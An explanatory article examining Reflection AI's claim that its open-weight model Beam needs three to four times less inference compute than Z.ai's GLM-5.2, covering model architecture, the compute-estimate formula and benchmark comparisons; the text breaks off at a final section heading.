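# Reflection AI's claim that Beam needs three to four times less compute than GLM-5.2

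## What did Reflection claim, and what are Beam and GLM-5.2?

Beam is a large language model for coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as a command line over many steps. Its maker, Reflection AI, is a New York startup founded by former Google DeepMind researchers and backed by Nvidia. Beam is the company's first open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run it on their own hardware.

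Reflection presented Beam on 5 October 2026 and compared it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Reflection said the two models score comparably on advanced reasoning benchmarks, but Beam uses three to four times less inference compute, which is the arithmetic needed to run a trained model. If the claim holds, Beam needs between a quarter and a third of the arithmetic that GLM-5.2 needs for the same work.

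### The wording of the claim

In its blog post of 5 October, Reflection promised "strong model capabilities at lower cost", as quoted in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). Its claim that Beam needs three to four times less compute is narrower. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this claim compares Beam only with GLM-5.2, and only on advanced reasoning benchmarks. It doesn't cover coding and agentic tasks, although Reflection designed Beam largely for them. For those tasks, the company told Fortune only that Beam delivers "competitive performance", and gave no multiple relative to a named rival.

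The number is also an estimate. Reflection calculated it from each model's size and the amount of text it generates, without measuring hardware use. The company described the figure as an approximate comparison, not a measured cost, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*.

The phrase about lower cost makes it easy to confuse compute with cost. The cost per task, which is what a customer pays for a finished piece of work, is the price of a token (a word or part of a word) multiplied by the number of tokens used. In a made-up example from Marshall, one model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 to fix a bug, for a total of 3 cents. A second model costs twice as much per token but fixes the same bug with 10,000, for a total of 2 cents, so it is cheaper to use despite its higher token price. Providers base token prices on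 hardware, demand and margin as well as the amount of computation, so a threefold saving in compute may not produce a threefold saving on the bill.

Fortune's report, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026), says Reflection called Beam three to four times more efficient than open models from *Western* companies. Pogorelec and Constantin both reported that the blog post applies that multiple to GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, is not a Western company. The post's chart of scores against tokens generated does include, by Marshall's list, the Western models Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, Nemotron 3 Ultra from Nvidia and Muse Glimmer from Meta. Perhaps Reflection made a second claim to Fortune on that basis, or perhaps Fortune changed the comparison in rewording it. Fortune paraphrased the claim and cited no benchmark for it, so there is little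 to test.

Reflection later loosened the wording. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam needs "3-4x less inference compute than many models of its class", which names no rival and, with "many", allows for exceptions. The 5 October version is the one worth examining because it compares two named models on a stated kind of test, so it could be wrong.

### The two models

Both models are mixtures of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model processes each token. Each model therefore has a total parameter count, which includes all its learned numbers, and an active parameter count, which includes only those used for a given token.

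| | Beam | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 501.3 billion | about 753 billion |
| Active parameters | 23.4 billion | about 40 billion |
| Layers | 52 | 78 |
| Context window | up to 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Release | preview 5 October 2026, weights 16 October 2026 | June 2026 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT |

Beam's sizes come from the technical report, and most press coverage rounds them to 501 billion and 23 billion. VentureBeat's *Z.ai's open-weights GLM-5.2 beats GPT-5.5* gives GLM-5.2's total size, context window and licence. The layer count comes from the model's configuration file, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* reproduces. The two licences hardly differ for a user. Both allow commercial use and modification, so outsiders can legally run the two models side by side.

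GLM-5.2 was available by 17 June, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about trying it in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), so Fortune's date of July is too late. Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. By the time Reflection announced Beam, GLM-5.2 was nearly four months old and no longer Z.ai's newest model. The comparison with GLM-5.2 may be sound, but it does not carry over to GLM-5.3, which could be better, give shorter answers, or both.

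On 5 October, Beam was available only to selected users from a waitlist, and Reflection was still running its final safety tests. Outsiders could not check much until 16 October, when the company put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026), the release included a standard version and several quantized ones, which store each number in fewer bits to reduce hardware requirements, at some loss of output quality. The technical report followed in November.

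The released version of Beam has a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Constantin gave the one-million figure on the day of the preview, and EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026) gave it as an upper limit when the weights came out. SnipVote's *Beam* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the 5 October post, gives 256K instead. That may reflect a limit on the preview version, though a machine summary is weak evidence for this, and the 256K figure doesn't apply to the weights that people can now download. A third figure, 16,384 tokens, is the length of the sequences Reflection used in pretraining, the first stage of training. Reflection extended the window to one million tokens in a later stage that it calls midtraining.

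### What happens when a model answers a prompt

Suppose a developer pastes a ten-line Python function into a chat window and adds, "This crashes on an empty list. Fix it." The request is 100 tokens long. The model writes 400 tokens of reasoning, in which it works out that the function divides by the length of the list, and then writes 100 tokens of corrected code. These numbers are invented, but the steps are the same for Beam and GLM-5.2.

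First, software splits the request into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which for Beam has 151,936 entries. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual variable name may take several. Developers choose their own vocabularies, so a token is not quite the same unit across models. The same function might be 100 tokens for one model and 110 for another.

The model then turns each token into a list of numbers (5,120 in Beam) and passes the list through its layers in order. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, uses earlier tokens to process the current one. The second, which contains most of the parameters, transforms each token separately. After the last layer, the model scores every entry in the vocabulary on how well it would serve as the next token, and the software running the model picks one.

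#### Experts

In an ordinary model, the second part of each layer is one large network, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture of experts instead has many smaller networks there, called experts. Beam has 256 experts in each of 49 layers, and its other three layers are ordinary. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts in a layer and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores.

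Beam's total and active parameter counts both follow from the configuration in Reflection's technical report. Each expert consists of three tables of 5,120 by 2,560 numbers, or about 39.3 million parameters. With 256 experts in each of 49 layers, the experts hold 493.3 billion parameters. Everything else in the model (attention, the three ordinary layers, the routers, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back) adds about 8.0 billion, for a total of 501.3 billion. Each token uses all of the 8.0 billion but only eight experts per layer, or 15.4 billion expert parameters across the 49 layers. That gives an active count of 23.4 billion, as Reflection stated.

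The other 478 billion parameters aren't used for that token, but the server keeps them in memory because the next token may go to a different eight experts. In the bug fix, 600 tokens pass through each layer and each goes to eight of 256 experts, which makes 4,800 assignments, an average of almost 19 per expert. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic a token takes, and the total number determines how much memory the model fills.

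#### Prefill and decode

The model handles the request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the input, here the 100 tokens of the developer's message. All of them are known in advance, so the hardware can process them together, which suits the chips that run these models. Prefill ends when the model is ready to produce its first new token.

During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, adding each token to the text before producing the next. The 500 tokens of reasoning and code take about 500 passes through the model, one after another, because each pass needs the previous token. A token takes about the same arithmetic in either phase, but decode is slower per token because the hardware has to fetch parameters from memory again for each pass. Servers reduce this slowdown by decoding for many users at once.

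Both models also come with a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead. The large model checks the guesses together and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Beam's draft model has 1.93 billion parameters. This method produces answers sooner without making them shorter, and the large model still has to do the computation for every token it keeps, plus some for guesses it rejects.

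The model generates the 400 tokens of reasoning in the same way as the corrected code, even though the developer may never look at them. A model that reached the same fix after 100 tokens of reasoning would write 200 tokens instead of 500, and so do well under half the decoding. Two models of equal size can therefore need quite different amounts of compute for the same task.

#### Attention and the KV cache

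To write the corrected line, the model needs the names of the function's variables, which it gets through attention. For each token, the model computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Here, a variable name from the pasted function can get a large weight and the word "it" a small one. Each layer does this many times with separate sets of queries, called heads. Beam has 48 heads per layer.

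The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model computes them once and stores them in memory, in what is called the KV cache. Prefill adds entries for the 100 input tokens, and each decode pass adds one more. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. The cache takes more memory as the text gets longer, and each user needs a separate one. Beam reduces this memory by having its 48 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, which makes the cache a sixth of the size it would otherwise be.

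The cache means the model doesn't have to recompute the keys and values of earlier tokens, but the model still has to read and compare them. The last token of the bug fix has 599 tokens before it, while the last token of a million-token context has nearly a million. In plain attention, the work per token grows in proportion to the number of earlier tokens, while the work in the experts stays the same.

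Reflection and Z.ai handle this growth differently. In Beam, five of every six layers are local, with access to a window of only 512 tokens. The remaining layers are global and have access to all the earlier tokens. Even in the short bug fix, by the 600th token, roughly the first 90 tokens are outside the local layers' window. Those tokens make up most of the developer's message, and only the global layers can still access the original function directly.

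GLM-5.2 uses sparse attention, which reads only some of the earlier tokens. A component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens for relevance and picks up to 2,048 of them, from anywhere in the text, for the attention step to use. The scoring also takes more work as the text gets longer, so Z.ai runs the indexer once every four layers and reuses its selection in the other three, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains. In the bug fix, the indexer can keep all 599 earlier tokens because they fit within the 2,048. It starts to leave tokens out only when the text is more than three times as long, which can happen when a coding agent opens a single large file.

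## How did Reflection arrive at three to four times?

Reflection multiplied each model's active parameters by the average number of tokens it generates, doubled the result, and compared the totals for Beam and GLM-5.2. As Pogorelec gives it, the published estimate is:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × average tokens generated

The result is in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition. The factor of 2 is the same for every model, so it cancels out when one total is divided by the other. The multiple of three to four therefore depends only on how many parameters each model uses per token and how many tokens it writes.

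### Where the factor of two comes from

Nearly all of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers. When a token passes through a table, the model multiplies each parameter by one of the numbers that represent the token, then adds the product to a running total. Each parameter therefore takes about two FLOPs per token. A table that turns three numbers into two has six parameters, so using it once takes about 12 FLOPs.

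By the same rule, Beam uses 46.8 billion FLOPs per token, since it has 23.4 billion active parameters. Reflection announced a rounded count of 23 billion in October, which gives 46 billion FLOPs. GLM-5.2 has about 40 billion active parameters, so it uses about 80 billion FLOPs per token.

The rule of two FLOPs per parameter is approximate. Beam's first table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, has 778 million parameters, but the model only looks up one row per token and does no multiplication. Counting the whole table therefore overstates the work by about 1.6 billion FLOPs per token, or 3 percent. A similar correction probably applies to GLM-5.2, in which case the ratio between the models would hardly change.

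Attention is a more important exception, because the formula covers only part of it. The formula includes the tables that produce a token's query, key and value, because they consist of parameters. The model then compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens by multiplying numbers it has computed from the text. This step uses no parameters, so the formula omits it and assigns the same 46 billion FLOPs to the first token of an answer and to the ten-thousandth.

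### What the claim implies about tokens

Dividing 80 billion by 46 billion gives 1.74. If Beam and GLM-5.2 wrote equally long answers, Beam would use 1.74 times less compute, well short of the claim. The rest has to come from the token ratio, which is the number of tokens GLM-5.2 generates on a task divided by the number Beam generates on it:

compute ratio = 1.74 × token ratio

For a threefold gap in compute, GLM-5.2 would have to write about 1.7 times as many tokens as Beam to finish the same work, and for a fourfold gap about 2.3 times as many. Using Beam's more precise count of 23.4 billion active parameters lowers the ratio of active parameters from 1.74 to 1.71 and raises the required token ratios to just under 1.8 and just over 2.3.

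Suppose Beam answers a hard physics question in 10,000 tokens and GLM-5.2 needs 20,000. At 46 billion FLOPs per token, Beam uses 0.46 quadrillion FLOPs. At 80 billion per token, GLM-5.2 uses 1.6 quadrillion. The ratio is 3.5, in the middle of Reflection's range, but only because GLM-5.2's answer is twice as long as Beam's. The ratio would be 2.6 if GLM-5.2 needed 15,000 tokens and 2.1 if it needed 12,000.

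The gap is the product of two factors, Beam's smaller active parameter count and its shorter answers. We can compare their contributions on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. For a threefold gap, each accounts for about half, because the active parameter ratio and the token ratio are both about 1.74, and 1.74 × 1.74 is about 3. For a fourfold gap, active parameters account for 40 percent and the token ratio for 60 percent.

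The active parameter counts are more reliable than the token counts. Each developer publishes its model's active count, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the configuration in enough detail to recompute Beam's. Active counts are also the same for every task, while token counts vary by question, benchmark and setting. Since the active parameter ratio is fixed at 1.74, the range from three to four must come entirely from the token ratio, which presumably differed between benchmarks.

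Reflection's technical report lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion total parameters, while other sources give 753 billion. The difference does not affect the multiple, because the estimate does not use total parameter counts.

### The same formula applied to other models

In its technical report, Reflection made the same claim about "many models of its class", not just GLM-5.2. The report also lists the active parameters of several rivals, so readers can calculate how many tokens each would have to generate per Beam token to use three to four times as much compute.

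| Model | Active parameters | FLOPs per token | Compute per token relative to Beam | Tokens per Beam token for a threefold gap | Tokens per Beam token for a fourfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 23 billion | 46 billion | 1 | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 80 billion | 1.74 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 82 billion | 1.78 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 110 billion | 2.39 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
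| Qwen 3.8 Max | 95 billion | 190 billion | 4.13 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 32 billion | 0.70 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

A three- to fourfold saving in compute would be easier for Beam to reach against some of these models than others. Beam would use about four times less compute than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max even if both wrote equally long answers, because Qwen has so many more active parameters. Against Nemotron 3 Ultra, Beam would need only modestly fewer tokens to use three times less compute. GLM-5.2 is a harder and more informative comparison because Beam's smaller size isn't enough to produce the claimed saving.

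DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the only model in the table with fewer active parameters than Beam. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with it. By Reflection's formula, Beam would use less compute than the DeepSeek model only if it generated less than 70 percent as many tokens, and a threefold advantage would require answers less than a quarter as long. The formula also doesn't fit the DeepSeek model neatly, because that model uses 16 billion active parameters to generate text but only 8 billion to process the prompt.

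Marshall applied the method to Muse Spark Open, which Meta released the day before Beam's weights came out. The model has 42 billion active parameters, so it needs about 1.8 times as much compute per token as Beam. Its compute per task can't be calculated because Meta has not published how many tokens it uses per task. That number would also depend on reasoning effort, which is set to the highest level by default and which Hugging Face advises developers to lower for easy tasks. A model therefore has no single average token count, and a published average is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it.

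### The chart and its data

The 5 October post has a chart of scores against tokens generated, which gives the token counts for Reflection's comparison. According to Marshall's list, the chart covers Beam, GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Muse Glimmer. It doesn't include DeepSeek, so it provides no evidence for Antonoglou's comparison with V4.1 Flash.

A chart of token counts doesn't directly show compute, because models can differ widely in the arithmetic they need per token. Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, would use about 2.4 times as much compute as GLM-5.2 for an answer of equal length. For Beam and GLM-5.2, the compute ratio is the ratio of their token counts multiplied by 1.74.

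Pogorelec describes the tests behind the compute claim only as advanced reasoning benchmarks. The likeliest candidates are the five in the technical report's table of mathematics, science and reasoning results:

- AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems
- GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many academic subjects
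- SciCode, in which models write programs that solve scientific problems
- CritPt, a test of research-level physics

The choice matters because the token ratio could be high on long physics problems and close to 1 on questions that both models answer quickly.

According to Pogorelec, the scores for competing models came from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, and DataCurve, a coding-data company. Pogorelec doesn't specify which scores came from which firm. Artificial Analysis probably supplied most of the reasoning scores and DataCurve the coding scores, since Reflection's technical report uses Artificial Analysis's evaluation for CritPt and DataCurve specialises in code. It is also unclear whether the two firms supplied the rivals' token counts, which matter more than the scores for the compute estimate.

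The chart's figures for Beam most likely came from Reflection, since Artificial Analysis had not finished testing the model. On the day of the announcement, Artificial Analysis posted that Reflection had given it access and that it was benchmarking Beam independently. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026) reproduces the post, in which the firm wrote that "early indicators" pointed to "one of the most token-efficient open models we've seen" at its level of intelligence. This provides some outside support for the token half of the estimate, but "verdict" is too strong a word for it. The post contains no token count, comparison with GLM-5.2 or compute multiple.

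If different organisations ran GLM-5.2 and Beam, differences in reasoning effort, answer length limit or prompt could change how much each model wrote and so distort the compute ratio. A 20 percent error in the token ratio produces a 20 percent error in the compute ratio, enough to turn 3.5 into 2.8. Reflection states in its technical report that it ran all evaluations at a reasoning effort of 512, the highest it shows for Beam. A comparison at a lower effort could give different results for both tokens and scores.

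Charts can also differ in what they count as a generated token. A separate chart in the technical report, which tracks Beam's efficiency on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, counts both the tokens the model writes and those it only reads from tools, such as the text a command line returns. The two ways of counting give the same number for a mathematics question answered without tools but can differ widely on a coding task, so a token ratio from one kind of chart shouldn't be used in a formula meant for the other.

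The compute ratio also depends on how the average is calculated. For example, GLM-5.2 might write 10,000 tokens per question on an easier benchmark and 50,000 on a harder one, while Beam writes 5,000 and 30,000. Averaging each model's tokens first and then dividing gives a token ratio of 1.71 and a compute ratio of 3.0. Averaging the two benchmarks' ratios instead gives 1.83 and 3.2. Both methods are legitimate, but the first gives more weight to questions with long answers, which is closer to how a bill would add up.

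### What Reflection disclosed about the estimate

Pogorelec advised readers to treat the compute figure "as a rough guide" and listed three things the formula leaves out. The first is prompt processing, or prefill. The formula multiplies only by the number of tokens a model generates, so it excludes the tokens the model reads. The second is attention, for the reason given above. The third is serving overhead, a loose term for the extra work of running a model on real hardware, such as moving data between chips or checking a draft model's guesses and then discarding them.

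Reflection was fairly open about the limits of its estimate. It published the formula with the caveat that the result does not measure inference cost. The list of what the formula leaves out may not have come from Reflection, since Pogorelec doesn't attribute it to anyone. But a technical reader could tell from the formula alone that it has no term for the prompt or the length of the context.

The caveat fits poorly with the rest of the post, though, because Reflection promised lower cost there, and the most striking number it offered in support doesn't measure cost. The technical report's abstract includes the multiple but neither the formula nor the caveat, so someone who first reads the claim there could easily take it for a measurement.

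Using less compute may not reduce cost by the same proportion. Reflection notes in the same technical report that most of the chips' arithmetic capacity sits idle during decode while they wait for memory. A model that needs a third of the arithmetic may therefore save much less than two thirds of the time. Researchers who compare chips face the same problem, and Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares AI hardware by its memory and the communication between chips as well as by FLOPs per second.

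### Why the estimate is reasonable for short prompts

The formula works well as an estimate of arithmetic alone when the prompt is short and the answer is long. Reading a token takes about the same arithmetic as writing one, so if the physics question is 200 tokens long, it adds 2 percent to Beam's total for a 10,000-token answer and 1 percent to GLM-5.2's total for a 20,000-token answer. The ratio between the models falls from 3.48 to 3.44, a much smaller change than the uncertainty in the token counts.

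Attention is also a small part of the work at this length, at least for Beam. In each layer, comparing a token with one earlier token and using that token's value takes about 25,000 FLOPs across the 48 heads. Most of Beam's layers attend to at most the previous 512 tokens, and only eight or nine attend to all earlier tokens. At the thousandth token of a text, attention takes roughly 0.8 billion FLOPs, less than 2 percent of the formula's total for that token. Halfway through a 10,000-token answer, it is still under 4 percent. GLM-5.2 can attend to up to 2,048 earlier tokens in each of its 78 layers, so attention may take a larger share of its work at these lengths. If so, the formula slightly understates Beam's advantage on short questions.

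Rough arithmetic like this has a good record in the field. In *Transformer Inference Arithmetic*, kipply (2022) used a few principles to estimate how fast language models run, and found that a very simple latency model fit real results well. But kipply was estimating time, so had to consider the KV cache, how the model is split across chips and how many requests are processed together, as well as the FLOPs. Reflection's formula covers only the FLOPs. It estimates the amount of arithmetic better when the prompt is short, but it still doesn't estimate time or money.

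Reflection made its claim about reasoning benchmarks, where the formula works best because questions are usually short and a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The formula would miss most of the work when a coding agent reads a large part of a codebase to change three lines, and coding agents are one of the main uses Reflection built Beam for.

The formula doesn't account for whether answers are right, so a model that gave up on every question after 100 tokens would appear far more efficient than both Beam and GLM-5.2. Antonoglou described a version of this problem to Marshall, saying that if developers penalise long answers "naively" during training, the model learns not to solve the task, because that takes fewer tokens. The multiple is therefore meaningful only if Beam's scores are comparable to GLM-5.2's.

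## Does Beam match GLM-5.2 in quality?

Reflection reports that Beam and GLM-5.2 are almost level at coding and command-line work. On Artificial Analysis's independent index of general ability, Beam scores 30 and GLM-5.2 scores 39. The index covers much more than the reasoning tests in Reflection's claim, so Beam could score lower on it and still match GLM-5.2 at reasoning. But the evidence that Beam does match it comes mostly from Reflection.

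### Why the scores have to be equal

A developer can easily cut a model's compute by accepting worse answers. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they write before they answer. On version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, while the cost of a task falls from $10.04 to $0.98. Both settings use the same model, so the tenfold saving doesn't mean the model has become more efficient.

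Suppose Beam uses 3.5 times less compute per question than GLM-5.2 but gets fewer answers right. It would be fairer to turn down GLM-5.2's effort until its score fell to Beam's, and then compare their compute. If that halved the length of GLM-5.2's answers, both models would write about the same amount. Beam would then use only 1.74 times less compute, and all of that saving would come from its smaller active parameter count.

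Failed attempts use compute too. If one model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and another solves 50 with 3.5 times as much compute per attempt, the second uses 2.8 times as much compute per solved task. Even that ratio may overstate the first model's advantage, since it might never solve some of the remaining tasks however often it tries.

### Reflection's scores

| Test | What the model has to do | Beam | GLM-5.2 |
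|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks on a command line | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete software engineering tasks as a coding agent | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Resolve issues in real software projects, often by changing several files | 65.5 | 62.1 |

The first two results are practically ties, since a gap of 0.9 points would be less than one task on a test of 100. Beam's lead of 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro is larger, but it may depend on how each company ran the test. GLM-5.2's scores of 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro and 81.0 on Terminal-Bench are the ones Z.ai published at launch, according to *GLM-5.2 Benchmarks and Specs* (Ineza, 2026). Reflection may have taken the Terminal-Bench score from one of the two outside firms that Pogorelec named as its sources for rivals' scores. If each developer tested its own model, they may have used different harnesses, the software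 that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. A better harness can raise a score without any change to the model.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 also distinguishes less well between strong models than it once did. Ineza notes that Z.ai's score on the test jumped from 62.0 to 81.0 in one model generation. Artificial Analysis has since moved its index to Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the best model scored 67 percent on that test when version 5 of the index launched. Two models that tie on the older test could have very different scores on the newer one.

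The compute claim concerns pure reasoning, but none of the three tests in the table measures only that. Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt come closest, though the exam also tests knowledge. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam, separates the two, with 500 questions of each kind. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 78 percent of the reasoning questions right but only 58 percent of the knowledge questions. A long chain of reasoning can help a model work out an answer, but it probably does little to supply a fact the model never learned. Two models could therefore get the same total on the exam with different strengths and very different answer lengths.

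CritPt is probably the better check on the claim. Its physics problems depend less on recall, and Reflection relied on Artificial Analysis's evaluation, which lowers the risk that the two models were tested under different conditions. A later version has 70 problems. Seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis now scores models only on the other 40.

Reflection said only that the two models' reasoning scores are comparable, without giving a margin. If Beam trails by a point or two, the compute ratio would hardly change, but if the gap is larger, GLM-5.2 might also need much less compute to reach Beam's score.

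### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a single number, the Intelligence Index. Beam scored 30 after its release, which put it tenth among open-weight models, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The leading open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.

GLM-5.2 has had at least three scores on this index because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests. In June it scored 51 on version 4.1. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs Grok 4.3* lists a score of 53 on version 4.1.1, and its *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* lists 39 on version 4.3. Between those two versions, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond and a banking test, replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 4.0, and added three tests of office work. The score fell because of these changes, and the new mix is evidently harder for GLM-5.2.

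FutureSearch doesn't say which version Beam's score of 30 comes from, but it is probably 4.3, judging by the dates and scores. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model architectures, saved a snapshot of version 4.3.2 scores on 24 October, eight days after Beam's weights came out (Raschka, 2026). When version 5 launched on 27 October, no model with released weights scored above 32 on it, so MiMo's 46 must be from an earlier version.

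The fair comparison is therefore Beam's 30 against GLM-5.2's 39, a gap of nine points. Using GLM-5.2's June score instead would give a gap of 21 points. Small revisions could still change the result a little, since the step from 4.1 to 4.1.1 moved GLM-5.2's score by two points. Artificial Analysis also marks some scores as estimates until it finishes testing. Neither the revisions nor the estimates seem likely to account for all nine points.

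Nine points is a substantial gap on this scale. GLM-5.2 scores 22 on version 4.3 with reasoning switched off, so Beam's score is about halfway between that and GLM-5.2's score at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5 scores 11 points lower on the same version at low effort than at maximum effort.

In an early post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., Artificial Analysis said it expected Beam to be token-efficient "for its level of intelligence." Beam then scored below GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's own index. The post may well be right about Beam's efficiency, but it doesn't support the claim that Beam matches GLM-5.2's quality with less compute.

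### What could explain the gap

Version 4.3 of the index has ten tests. Three of them, SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, are probably among the reasoning benchmarks behind Reflection's claim. The other seven cover office work, command-line tasks, long documents, and whether a model knows facts and avoids making them up.

Beam might match GLM-5.2 on the three reasoning tests and fall behind on the other seven. If all ten tests counted equally, which is a simplification, Beam would have to trail by an average of about 13 points on those seven to account for the overall gap. That is a large difference, but it is possible. Beam has a third fewer total parameters than GLM-5.2, and larger models tend to store more facts. Reflection also concentrated on coding and reasoning, which may have left Beam weaker at spreadsheets and business documents.

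Alternatively, the shortfall could be spread across all ten tests. Beam would then trail on reasoning too, and the compute claim's assumption of equal quality would be false. The total alone can't show which is the case, but it does show that a buyer shouldn't assume "comparable" results on a few reasoning benchmarks extend to general work.

Reflection's penalty on long answers may have lowered Beam's scores. When Marshall asked what Beam had given up to be brief, Antonoglou said, "You don't give up anything." He argues that enough reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, teaches it to solve a task and keep the answer short at the same time. The index can't settle the question. Raschka points out that training data, reasoning settings and architecture all affect scores, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to any one design choice.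 A direct test would compare Beam with a second version trained in the same way but without the penalty.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for agents that do tax work, provides a narrower independent comparison. Beam scored 1.2 percent at maximum effort, against 4.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 4 percent for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of the Western models on Reflection's chart, each scored 0.4 percent. The order fits the index, but the scores are too low to be strong evidence. The listed scores are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 graded attempts. If so, Beam succeeded three times, GLM-5.3 eleven times, and Inkling and Nemotron once each.

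### Was GLM-5.2 the right model to compare with?

GLM-5.2 was a good model to compare with Beam because its coding scores are close to Beam's and its active parameter count, which Reflection's formula requires, is public. Anyone can also download it and repeat the comparison.

But comparing Beam with GLM-5.2 favoured Beam. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed GLM-5.2 among the less token-efficient open-weight models at its level, and comparison with a model that writes long answers makes Beam's saving look larger. GLM-5.2 was also no longer Z.ai's newest model. Reflection may have chosen it before GLM-5.3 came out, since such tests take time to run, but customers choosing a model in October could already use GLM-5.3.

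Beam's score of 30 on version 4.3 of the index is not evidence that it nearly matches GLM-5.3, which scored 32 on version 5, tied for the highest among open-weight models. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because open-weight models fell further behind on version 5, where the best of them trailed the overall leader by 12 points, up from 3.

According to Huxiu's *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (2026), Reflection said that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the tokens and compute of models such as the newer GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on reasoning tasks of similar difficulty. This is hard to reconcile with Reflection's formula, because tokens and compute can fall by the same factor only if the models have equal active parameter counts. The formula also requires that count for GPT-6 Luna, which is a closed model. Pogorelec and Constantin both name GLM-5.2, so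 Huxiu may have confused the versions or merged two separate claims.

#### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a more difficult rival for Beam than GLM-5.3, because it combines much higher coding scores with fewer active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters when writing | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 23 billion | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 81.0 | 44.0 |
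| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 90.6 | 74.2 |

On DeepSWE, the DeepSeek model solves about five tasks for every three that Beam solves. On Terminal-Bench, it fails fewer than 10 percent of tasks, while Beam fails about 20 percent. An October update, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, ties with GLM-5.3 at 32 on version 5 of the index. It also scores 28 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest of any open-weight model. FrontierCode 2.0 grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them.

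Reflection may have left DeepSeek off its token chart for an innocent reason, such as a lack of comparable token counts for a recent model. But without that data, Antonoglou's favourable comparison with V4.1 Flash rests on the early indicators in a post by Artificial Analysis, which he cited to Marshall. That post doesn't mention DeepSeek, and it praises Beam only relative to models at its level.

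#### Beam as a workhorse

According to Huxiu, Reflection's website describes Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2 on coding and agentic tasks, close to Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and behind leading models such as Kimi K3 in absolute capability. Kimi K3's score of 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is consistent with that. Antonoglou calls Beam a workhorse or "flash" model, meaning a fast, mid-sized model that developers use for everyday work. He told Marshall that models of this size generate the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models.

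This is a sensible answer to the complaint that Beam ranks only tenth. A company that handles millions of routine requests may not need the best model, and a cheaper one that handles them well enough is useful even if it fails on harder work. FutureSearch also cites a report in The Information that Reflection plans a larger model for early 2027, which would fit with a more modest role for Beam.

The answer works less well against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is in the same class as Beam. Antonoglou himself named DeepSeek as one of the labs that make workhorse models. Beam is also the larger of the two models per token, so lower scores can't be excused by its size.

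## Does Beam really need fewer tokens?

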